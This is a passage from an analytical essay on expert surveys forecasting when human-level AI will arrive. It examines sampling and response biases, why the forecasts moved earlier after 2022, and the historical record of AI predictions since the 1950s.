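| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | No significant difference reported | Unclear |

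Region is the one characteristic with a clear difference in both replies and dates. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023 they put it 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. They gave 624 of the 1,609 HLMI answers that Grace and colleagues sorted by region, or 39%. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their share of the people invited was

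39% / 0.84 ≈ 46%.

Giving them that share would shift about 7% of the total weight to people whose dates are 11 years earlier, and make the combined date about 0.8 years earlier. The bias therefore makes the published date too late, as AI Impacts also concludes, but only slightly. This estimate assumes that living in Asia and having studied there are the same thing, since the journal paper gives the 84% for people in Asia and the *FAQ* gives it for people who studied there as undergraduates. The gap in dates between Asia and North America was very wide in 2016, so the same shortage of replies would have biased the combined date more then.

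The under-representation of women among respondents affects the result less, because women were only about one in ten of the researchers invited. Even if women's forecasts were 20 years later than men's, weighting them by women's share of those invited would delay the combined date by only about eight months.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that junior researchers are over-represented. She told Scientific American that she ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email her asking for more work (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024). The low response rate among highly cited authors supports her suspicion. However, neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the comparison by citations split 229 people into four groups,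 which are small enough that two could differ by a decade without the difference being statistically significant.

### People who stay away because of their views

The critics in Scientific American's article mostly object to the questions about human extinction, but some of their criticism also bears on the dates. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

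That assumption applies to the questions about HLMI's effects. Respondents to the timing questions could answer "never", and some did. But if people who doubt that HLMI is possible leave the survey because of the questions about effects, it loses some of the most distant dates, and the combined date is too early. Mitchell's reason for not replying, a full inbox, is less of a problem because it has no obvious connection with beliefs about HLMI.

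Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' reply, mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested about 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though she thinks that figure unlikely. In 2023 that would have been 8.5% of everyone reached. If those people gave HLMI an average chance of 20% by 2047, and everyone else matched the respondents' 50%, the true average would be about 47.5%. The published date would then be two or three years too early.

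AI safety researchers tend to expect human-level AI soon, so they could bias the date in the same direction by replying more often. Grace agrees that they probably do reply more often, and says that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. She argues that there are too few safety researchers to affect the date much. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had given that much to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

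The larger figure gives a rough upper limit. If that 10.3% all gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, everyone else's average would be 45%, and removing the whole group would delay the date by about five years. A fair sample would include some of these people, so the error from having too many of them should be smaller. The limit is only rough because a safety researcher could have chosen the next option down, "a lot". AI Impacts checked its extinction-risk result by looking only at respondents who had thought little about the subject, and found the same median. Anyone with the anonymised 2023 answers could repeat that check for the HLMI date.

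Mitchell also criticises AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. Adding four other venues in 2023 made almost no difference to the HLMI date, but those venues publish general AI research. People who study the social effects of AI may answer differently.

### Researchers at the leading companies

AI Impacts can only invite people who publish. In the 2024 round, it warned that researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI systems are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Payment and reminders can't correct this. Among those invited in 2023, people in industry were also less likely to reply than academics.

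Some evidence suggests that the missing researchers would give earlier dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities including Berkeley and Stanford. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers of explosive growth, in which AI that does AI research speeds up its own improvement. The sample is small, and the interviews are only indirect evidence about dates, because someone can doubt explosive growth and still expect HLMI fairly soon.

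Suppose researchers at frontier companies make up a tenth of the field, the 2024 round missed all of them, and they would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042. Adding them would raise the average for that year from 50% to 53% and bring the 50% date forward by two or three years. The effect is small because every researcher counts equally. It would be much larger if they were given extra weight for their access to unpublished work, but they also have a financial interest in their employers' success.

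The selection effects we can estimate therefore each shift the forecast dates by a few years, and they partly cancel. Selection would have to be far stronger than these estimates suggest to explain the decades between the HLMI and FAOL dates.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Other studies have chosen forecasters for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. Over four months they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers encouraged them to be accurate and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

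One question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. According to Hadshar, who wrote up these results with the Institute, this meant a single, publicly known system that could

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it,
- answer questions well across many fields,
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less.

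Forecasters gave the years by which they thought this had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of happening. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Group | Forecasters | 5% date | 50% date | 95% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Experts in AI | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

The experts' 2046 is close to the 2047 that AI Impacts got for HLMI a year later, but the two questions were too different for one date to confirm the other. A system could meet all four conditions without being able to wire a house or being cheaper than a human worker. Fewer than 60 of the 169 participants answered, and fewer than half of the experts who did were experts in AI. The range from 2035 to 2120 describes how unsure a typical superforecaster was, not how much superforecasters disagreed or how far the median might move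 with a different sample.

The tournament also asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 43% by 2070. A questionnaire after the tournament instead defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or AI that had changed the world about as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave this a median chance of 13% by 2070, and the 59 experts gave it 25%. The change in wording therefore lowered the superforecasters' answer by about 30 points, while they and the experts differed by 12 points on the same question. Some of the 30-point drop may have another cause, since the questionnaire offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion.

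These forecasts weren't independent of the surveys either. In its written arguments, one team cited both AI Impacts' 2059 date for HLMI and forecasts on Metaculus. When forecasters have read each other's numbers, agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey on when AGI might arrive. The 59 who allowed the organisers to share their answers gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of their answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and none of them gave a date after 2045.

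The definition of AGI was close to AI Impacts' definition of FAOL. Machines had to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, and respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. Yet the FAOL date from December 2024 was 2098, 65 years later than the safety leaders' date for AGI. The easier target must explain part of the gap, since the last tenth of jobs may take much longer than the rest, and the safety leaders had also seen another 14 months of progress. Including physical jobs didn't make their dates much later. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer work.

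People who expect AGI to be a century away have little reason to make AI safety their career, so a summit of its leaders will contain few of them, regardless of when AGI will arrive. The organisers also chose whom to invite. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises a similar concern about AI researchers in general, but the effect should be much stronger among safety leaders. The safety leaders may still be right. They have probably thought about the question for longer than most AI researchers, which may be why some of them forecast early dates. But their agreement adds little evidence, because people who held this view were more likely to be at the summit.

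### Whether any group has earned more weight

Superforecasters probably have the best forecasting record, but it comes from shorter-range questions. Skill at forecasting next year's events may not help much with a technology that could be decades away. AI researchers know the technology better, and people at frontier companies see results before anyone else, but neither advantage is evidence of a record of accurate forecasts.

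Superforecasters and experts don't differ in a consistent direction. In 2022 the superforecasters put advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Different people answered different questions in the two years, so this doesn't show that superforecasters changed their minds. But nobody could correct the dates by assuming that superforecasters always give later ones than experts.

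Weighting individuals by how well they have forecast AI so far would make more sense. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One year of results was unlikely to separate them. Epoch AI points out that large gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, may or may not lead to wider effects on society. Two people can therefore agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much work would remain once AI had passed the tests, so that one expects HLMI in 2030 and the other in 2060.

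## Why the predicted dates moved earlier

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. To see how much of that drop came from forecasters changing their minds, we need to know what the same forecasters would have said if they had learned nothing new.

### What a revision should look like

People who use evidence well expect to change their minds, but they can't know in advance which way. Suppose Grete gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and is waiting for the result of a large experiment, which she thinks has a 40% chance of succeeding. Success would raise her forecast to 65%, and failure would lower it to 40%. On average she expects to end up at

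0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%,

which is where she started. If the average came to 55%, she would already have reason to say 55%. An average of many such forecasts shouldn't drift in a predictable direction either, unless the forecasters share a mistake.

This rule applies to the probability of HLMI by a given year. The 50% date can drift predictably even when the forecaster is consistent. For someone who thinks HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, a median 45 years away in 2016 is still 45 years away in 2022, so 2061 becomes 2067. Nothing has happened except that HLMI hasn't arrived. Their probabilities still obey the rule. With a median of 45 years, the chance of arrival within six years is 8.8%. If HLMI arrives in that time, the probability that it exists by 2061 goes to 100%, and otherwise it falls to 45.2%. The average is

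0.088 × 100% + 0.912 × 45.2% = 50%.

Other people may expect HLMI at about a particular time, perhaps because they have extrapolated a trend in computing. If they are nearly sure that it will arrive between 2050 and 2072, its absence in 2022 gives them no reason to change their predicted date of 2061. The expected wait therefore shrinks by a year every year.

| Round | Constant chance each year, nothing learned | Fixed year, nothing learned | Actual 50% date |
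| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2061 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2067 | 2061 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2068 | 2061 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2069 | 2061 | 2042 |

The researchers' combined forecast in 2016 was much closer to a constant yearly chance. According to Grace and colleagues, it gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, while a constant chance with a median of 45 years gives about 13%. If the researchers had learned nothing new by 2024, their date should have moved to the late 2060s. Opinion therefore moved by about 27 years relative to a constant chance, more than the 19-year difference between the 2016 and 2024 dates.

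### Before the drop

By this measure, researchers' predicted date for HLMI had already moved seven years earlier by 2022, although the published date moved by only one year. But the early rounds were small, with 259 answers on HLMI in 2016 and 461 in 2022. Sampling error alone could shift the difference between the 2016 and 2022 dates by up to about nine years either way, so we can't tell whether opinion changed.

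Sampling error could also explain why the FAOL date moved 28 years later over those six years. The FAOL question had even fewer answers and a flatter curve, so sampling error could account for a difference of up to about 45 years.

When the same people are surveyed twice, a change in the forecasts can't come from the second group being more optimistic to begin with. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. These 49 people saw the original definition of HLMI and the same question format. The date by which their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. A constant yearly chance would have moved it only to about 2065, so if the change was real, they had become about 11 years more pessimistic. With so few people, though, the change was not statistically significant.

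Most forecasts for narrower tasks also moved later, including 15 of the 18 that date from 2016. The passage of time can cause this even if experts haven't become more pessimistic. If a 2016 forecast put a task five years away, its predicted date was 2021. Anyone who thought in 2022 that machines still couldn't do the task had to name a later year, even if they had become more optimistic about it. The predicted date for HLMI was too far away to be forced later in this way.

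Before 2022, predicted dates for some tasks had already moved much earlier. Zhang and colleagues report that the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 in the 2016 answers to 2034 in their own 2019 survey, and they suggest that advances in language processing may be the reason. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so much of their data isn't directly comparable with the other rounds. The new respondents in 2019 still put human-level AI at about the same date as the 2016 respondents had, even though the predicted date for a bestseller had moved 25 years earlier.

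Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier surveys on human-level AI and found that the forecasts had tended to move further into the future since 2016. Given this trend and the later dates for FAOL and most tasks, a careful observer in the summer of 2022 would have guessed that the HLMI date would stay the same or move later, but the next revision moved it 13 years earlier.

The survey's history gives little evidence that researchers revise their forecasts in a predictable direction. The HLMI date moved earlier in all three revisions, but three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. Sensible revisions also don't have to go each way equally often. Someone waiting for a rare breakthrough should push the date back slightly in most years and bring it forward a long way in a few.

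### Chance, sample and wording

The drop between 2022 and 2023 is the largest revision of the HLMI date and the one with the best data. Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version of Yuen's test on the respondents who gave years. It compares trimmed means, which are averages taken after discarding a set share of the highest and lowest answers. The test statistic is

T = (M₁ − M₂) / √(d₁ + d₂),

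where M₁ and M₂ are the trimmed means in the two rounds, and d₁ and d₂ are the squares of their standard errors. The bootstrap then resamples the answers many times to see how often a value of T this large would appear if the two groups held the same opinion.

The trimmed mean number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4, p = 0.0001). For FAOL it fell by 37.5 (95% confidence interval 13 to 62, p = 0.0052). Respondents' answers were counted in years from the survey, so people who kept the same predicted date would have given answers a little over a year shorter. Even the lower end of the HLMI interval is several times larger than that change.

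This leaves out the half of the sample who gave probabilities for fixed years. Their forecasts must have moved earlier too, because the date they gave in 2023, though later than the other half's, was still earlier than the combined date from 2022.

AI Impacts expanded its sample from two publication venues to six in 2023, but this explains little of the drop. Respondents from the two original conferences and those from the new venues differed by only three months on HLMI. For the new venues to explain the drop, the original group would still have had to give dates near 2060, and the newcomers, who made up 42% of the sample, would have had to give dates about 31 years earlier, or roughly six years away. For FAOL the groups differed by 6.3 years, which could shift the combined date by less than three years, compared with a drop of 48. On 30 of the 32 narrower tasks included in both rounds,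 the groups were within seven months of each other.

This check compares venues within one year, so it can't show whether the people publishing at the same conferences had changed between surveys. The 2022 survey invited people who had published in 2021, and the 2023 survey invited those who had published in 2022, so optimistic newcomers to the field could have moved the predicted date earlier. But in 2023, time spent in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. Differences in who replied are also unlikely to explain the 13-year shift, since the response rate fell only from 17% to 15%.

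The wording of the HLMI question stayed the same, but AI Impacts changed how it analysed answers of "never". In 2022, it replaced them with the most distant year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. If this had any effect, it would have made the 2023 dates *later*.

What remains is a real change of opinion.

### How large the change was

The drops of 13 and 48 years look more modest when expressed as probabilities. For HLMI, a simple curve through the 2022 dates gives about a 37% chance by 2047, and the 2023 forecast gives 50%. The odds rose from about 0.6 to 1, a factor of 1.7. To justify that increase, the evidence only had to be 1.7 times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2047 as in a world where it doesn't.

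The forecast probability of FAOL by 2116 rose from about 37% in 2022 to 50% in 2023, almost exactly the same change as for HLMI. The wait until the 50% date fell by 35% for both events, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for FAOL, so the FAOL date moved by more years only because it was further away to begin with.

We can also ask how large a revision to expect from a consistent forecaster. Every forecast eventually ends at 0% or 100%, when the event has either happened or failed to happen. For someone who starts at probability *p* and never revises predictably, the squares of all the changes along the way must add up, on average, to

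*p*(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.37, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.233. If evidence about HLMI by 2047 came in at a steady rate over the 25 years from 2022, fourteen months' share of this would be about 0.011, which corresponds to a typical change of ten percentage points, compared with the actual change of 13.

The previous six years look stranger. In 2016, a similar curve gave HLMI about a 38% chance by 2047, so the forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. If evidence had arrived steadily, the forecast would have moved about 20 points, up or down. Evidence doesn't arrive steadily, and sampling error may hide a real change of several points. But if one of the two periods needs a special explanation, the earlier one is the better candidate. Researchers may have reacted too little to developments before 2022 and then caught up.

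The average also doesn't show how many researchers changed their answers. It could have risen 13 points because nearly everyone moved a little, or because one researcher in five went from 20% to 85% and the rest didn't move. AI Impacts has not published matched answers from people who took part in both rounds, so we can't tell which happened.

### Which forecasts moved

Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both rounds and later for the other 11. If researchers had simply become more excited about AI, we would expect all the forecasts to have moved earlier. If each task were equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, at least 21 would move earlier about one time in 18. The tasks are not fully independent, because each respondent forecast four of them, so the split is weaker evidence of a general shift than that figure suggests.

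The predicted dates for the tasks moved 1.0 years earlier on average, compared with 13 years for HLMI. The proportional difference is smaller because most of the tasks were not far away. A task with the average shift that was eight years away in 2023 had been about ten years away in 2022, so the wait fell by about a fifth, compared with about a third for HLMI.

Grace and colleagues also ran Yuen's test on each of the 32 tasks. Seven showed a change significant at the 5% level, and all seven were expected sooner than before. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Five of the seven tasks involve language or speech: writing a bestseller, transcribing speech, translating speech in a new language, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The other two are making a video of a scene from a new angle and having a two-legged robot beat the fastest human runners over five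 kilometres.

Even these results need correcting for the fourteen months between the surveys, because the test compares years from each survey rather than calendar dates. After that correction, only writing a bestseller still has a confidence interval that excludes zero change. AI Impacts notes that the predicted wait for this task fell by more than half, which puts the new date at around 2030.

The occupations differ even more from one another. The predicted wait for automation fell by 22 years for AI researchers (interval 9 to 35) and not at all for truck drivers. Truck driving was only about 12 years away, so its wait could not have fallen as far, but a drop of a third, as for HLMI, would have been around four years. The confidence interval rules out a drop of more than two and a half years.

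Grace and colleagues' 10% dates moved slightly later between the 2016 and 2023 rounds. For HLMI they went from 2025 in 2016 to 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023, and for FAOL from 2036 to 2050 and then 2037. The 2023 respondents were still more optimistic than those of 2016 about the middle of the century. As with the narrower tasks, part of the shift to later dates comes from the passage of time. With a constant yearly chance, the 10% date for HLMI would have stayed nine years away, moving from 2025 in the 2016 round to 2032 in the 2023 round.

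### Evidence or publicity

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two survey rounds. Grace and colleagues mention it as part of a year of broad progress in AI. They also mention two widely publicised open letters on AI safety and governments beginning to discuss regulation. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because of what the new systems could do or because the general mood influenced them.

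The pattern across tasks suggests that experts were responding to evidence rather than to excited headlines. ChatGPT showed that a machine could write fluently and answer open-ended questions. It showed much less about folding laundry, assembling LEGO or playing StarCraft, and the forecasts for those three tasks barely changed. Headlines alone would have given experts little reason to predict earlier dates for writing novels but not for driving lorries.

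Answers about the effects of AI point the same way. Both open letters warned about the dangers of AI, so respondents who were repeating the news should have become more worried. Instead, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. (Worry did grow later. Portfolio reports that the median answer to a similar question doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.)

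Researchers also did not come to see AI progress as generally more explosive. Their median answers about explosive growth from AI doing research were the same in 2022 and 2023. The share who said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there rose only from 56% to 60%, still below the 67% recorded in 2016. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about HLMI without seeing much new acceleration in their own work. This fits with the striking progress having been in language models while most researchers worked on something else.

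The forecasts for mathematics are harder to explain as a response to new evidence. HLMI includes proving publishable theorems, yet the trimmed mean forecast for that task changed by only a month, with an interval of seven years either way. In 2022 respondents expected HLMI well after the hardest tasks on the list, but by 2023 most of that gap had gone. They may reasonably have concluded from ChatGPT that one general system would learn the remaining tasks quickly. But they may also have moved a vague, distant date because it felt closer, and not changed the theorem date because the more specific question made them think about it.

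In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the predicted date for AI writing a bestseller moved 25 years earlier between 2016 and 2019, while the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier. If progress in language is good evidence about HLMI, it should also have affected the HLMI forecast in 2019.

Publicity can also give researchers evidence. Someone who worked on computer vision in 2022 may not have followed language models closely, and may have learned what they could do only when everyone began to talk about ChatGPT. That update would be correct but late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that one strength of repeated surveys is that they can capture how experts update on major events, such as the release of GPT-3, an earlier language model. GPT-3 came out in 2020, yet in the next AI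 Impacts survey, in 2022, the predicted HLMI date was within a year of the 2016 prediction. Either researchers learned little about HLMI from GPT-3, or many of them took it into account only after ChatGPT.

In the 2024 round, the HLMI date moved five years earlier and the FAOL date another 18. This is some evidence against the 2023 forecast having been an overreaction to a year of excitement, since we might expect an overreaction to partly reverse as the excitement faded. The forecast chance of HLMI by 2047 rose from 50% to about 57%. Portfolio's account includes no significance test, but if the same share of respondents answered on HLMI as in 2023, sampling error in the difference should be at most about four points, so the rise is probably real.

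The dates moved earlier a second time, which makes a passing panic over ChatGPT a less likely explanation. The test would have been stronger if excitement about AI had faded in 2024, but it hardly did. The second move could also mean that researchers had still not fully caught up in 2023. Some may have followed the links in the invitation from AI Impacts, started from the old date and adjusted too little.

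Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier over a similar period. Grace and colleagues cite a median Metaculus date for AGI of 2039 in 2023, which had fallen to 2031 by 2025 and has since moved about a year later. The agreement suggests that researchers weren't reacting to something peculiar to their own field. But both groups read the same news, so their agreement doesn't show whether they responded to evidence or to mood.

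### How to tell the two apart

Knowing exactly when forecasters received a piece of evidence would help show how much it changed their predictions. A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute happened to be open when a relevant result was published. It asked a panel of experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which makes these measurements, added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Comparing forecasts made before and after that day would show how much this result changed predictions, if enough experts answered in the last three days.

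AI Impacts could test more cleanly whether forecasts already reflect recent test results by showing half of the respondents a short, neutral summary of those results before asking for an HLMI date, and showing the other half nothing. If respondents had already taken the results into account, the two groups should give the same dates. A large difference would mean that many researchers were forecasting without evidence that was already public. AI Impacts could also invite everyone from the previous round again, as Zhang and colleagues did, and ask those who gave a different date what had changed their minds.

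### Whether the newer date is better

It is much easier to show that opinion changed than that it improved, because a survey can measure change correctly if its errors stay the same in each round. If AI Impacts' wording made every HLMI forecast a third too short, the 2022 and 2023 forecasts would both be wrong, but the percentage drop between them would be right. In 2023, the two question formats still gave HLMI dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the whole revision since 2022.

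The 2023 respondents knew nearly everything the 2022 respondents did, plus what had happened since. This is a reason to prefer the newer forecast, because forecasters who use evidence well become more accurate, on average, as they see more of it. But it is unclear whether the respondents adjusted their forecasts by about the right amount. Someone who moves from 37% to 50% after a burst of news can end up with a worse forecast despite having more information.

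The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 37% chance of existing by 2047, and the 2023 forecast gave it 50%. We can score each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if HLMI exists by 2047, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If HLMI exists by then, the 2022 forecast scores (1 − 0.37)² ≈ 0.40 and the 2023 forecast scores (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25. If it doesn't, they score 0.14 and 0.25. The 2023 forecast therefore has the better expected score only if the right probability, given everything people could have known in October 2023, was above about 43.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

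We can't tell from the test results that changed researchers' forecasts for novels and speech whether that probability was above or below 43.5%. We would need to know how much of the remaining work needed to reach HLMI such progress completes, and researchers who agree about the test results still disagree about that.

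## The record of predictions since the 1950s

Researchers have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. If experts regularly expect such machines too soon, we could correct for this by moving the dates in today's surveys later. The famous early predictions seem to justify a large correction, but the rest of the record is less clear.

### The early optimists

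Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 lecture that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), he and Allen Newell published the lecture in the journal *Operations Research* early the next year. Simon expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future". He gave no date, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

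Simon's most quoted prediction was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Lists of failed forecasts, such as *Overly Optimistic AI Claims*, date it to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960, which puts its deadline in 1980.

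Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at gardening, it can make sense to leave the gardening to people. Simon's claim therefore still covers "any work". He didn't say that machines would be cheaper, so his claim is easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' definitions, but it was wrong by a wide margin.

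Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". That meant by the 1990s, though people could disagree about what counts as "substantially" solved. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article to doubt the quotation.

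In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. The achievements he predicted differed a little, but he placed them 20, 16 and 24 years away, respectively.

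Other experts at the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs heard John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, argue that progress would be faster, and replied that he was "not at all converted". Most early AI papers didn't mention how fast the field would move, so we don't know how many researchers agreed with Simon.

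### A poll from 1972

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, gives the 63 answers on when a computing system would show adult human intelligence.

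| Answer | Respondents | Falls due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 |

Nearly three-quarters of the respondents to Michie's survey chose 50 years or more. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Grace points out that their median of 50 years was longer than the median in almost every survey since. It was also longer than the 45 years that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2016.

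The options were coarse, however. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. If the people who chose 50 years held views spread evenly between 20 and 50, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie wrote little about the method in his paper, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked how confident the respondents were.

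When Grace wrote in 2015, only the 17 forecasts with the shortest horizons had failed. The 50-year forecasts failed in 2022, when human-level AI still did not exist, raising the total to 37 of 63, or 59%. This group was somewhat too optimistic, but far less so than Simon. If its members had been asked when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, a majority would have given a date that was too early, though we can't yet measure by how much.

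### Ninety-five predictions

The claim that human-level AI is always about twenty years away comes in large part from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The paper drew on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

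Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50% chance if it included probabilities, and the median expert's answer if it was a survey. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge how to read phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

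Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. They suggested that experts and non-experts might be guessing in much the same way. They also had reason to expect poor forecasts, because experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, whereas the arrival of human-level AI is a single event about which most forecasters never get feedback.

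The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace explains that the column used to identify experts in the public dataset actually marks predictions that rested on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Exactly 62 entries carry that label, and no column records who was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, therefore appear as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

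Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the differences between groups are rough. Still, the preference for dates about twenty years away comes mainly from AGI researchers and futurists. Other AI researchers, who most resemble the people AI Impacts surveys, made almost as many predictions for more than 75 years ahead as for 10 to 25 years ahead.

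### What is wrong with the collection

AI Impacts revised the same data for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. Removing the surveys matters because the original collection gave Michie's 63 respondents the same weight as one public statement.

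Even the cleaned collection is narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three predictions date from between 1971 and 1992, about two of the six decades covered, so the collection can't show that people gave the same answer whenever they were asked.

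AI Impacts found that the six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been

(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Predictions made before and after 2000 looked similar, and the correlation between the year a prediction was made and the number of years it gave until high-level machine intelligence was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within about twenty years of each other, which left little time for a trend to appear.

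People who volunteer a prediction in public also differ from people who answer a survey. Someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it, and journalists have more reason to quote them. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, the dates predicted in the surveys ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later than those in the statements, and were typically about a decade later. A correction based on public statements would therefore be too large if applied to surveys.

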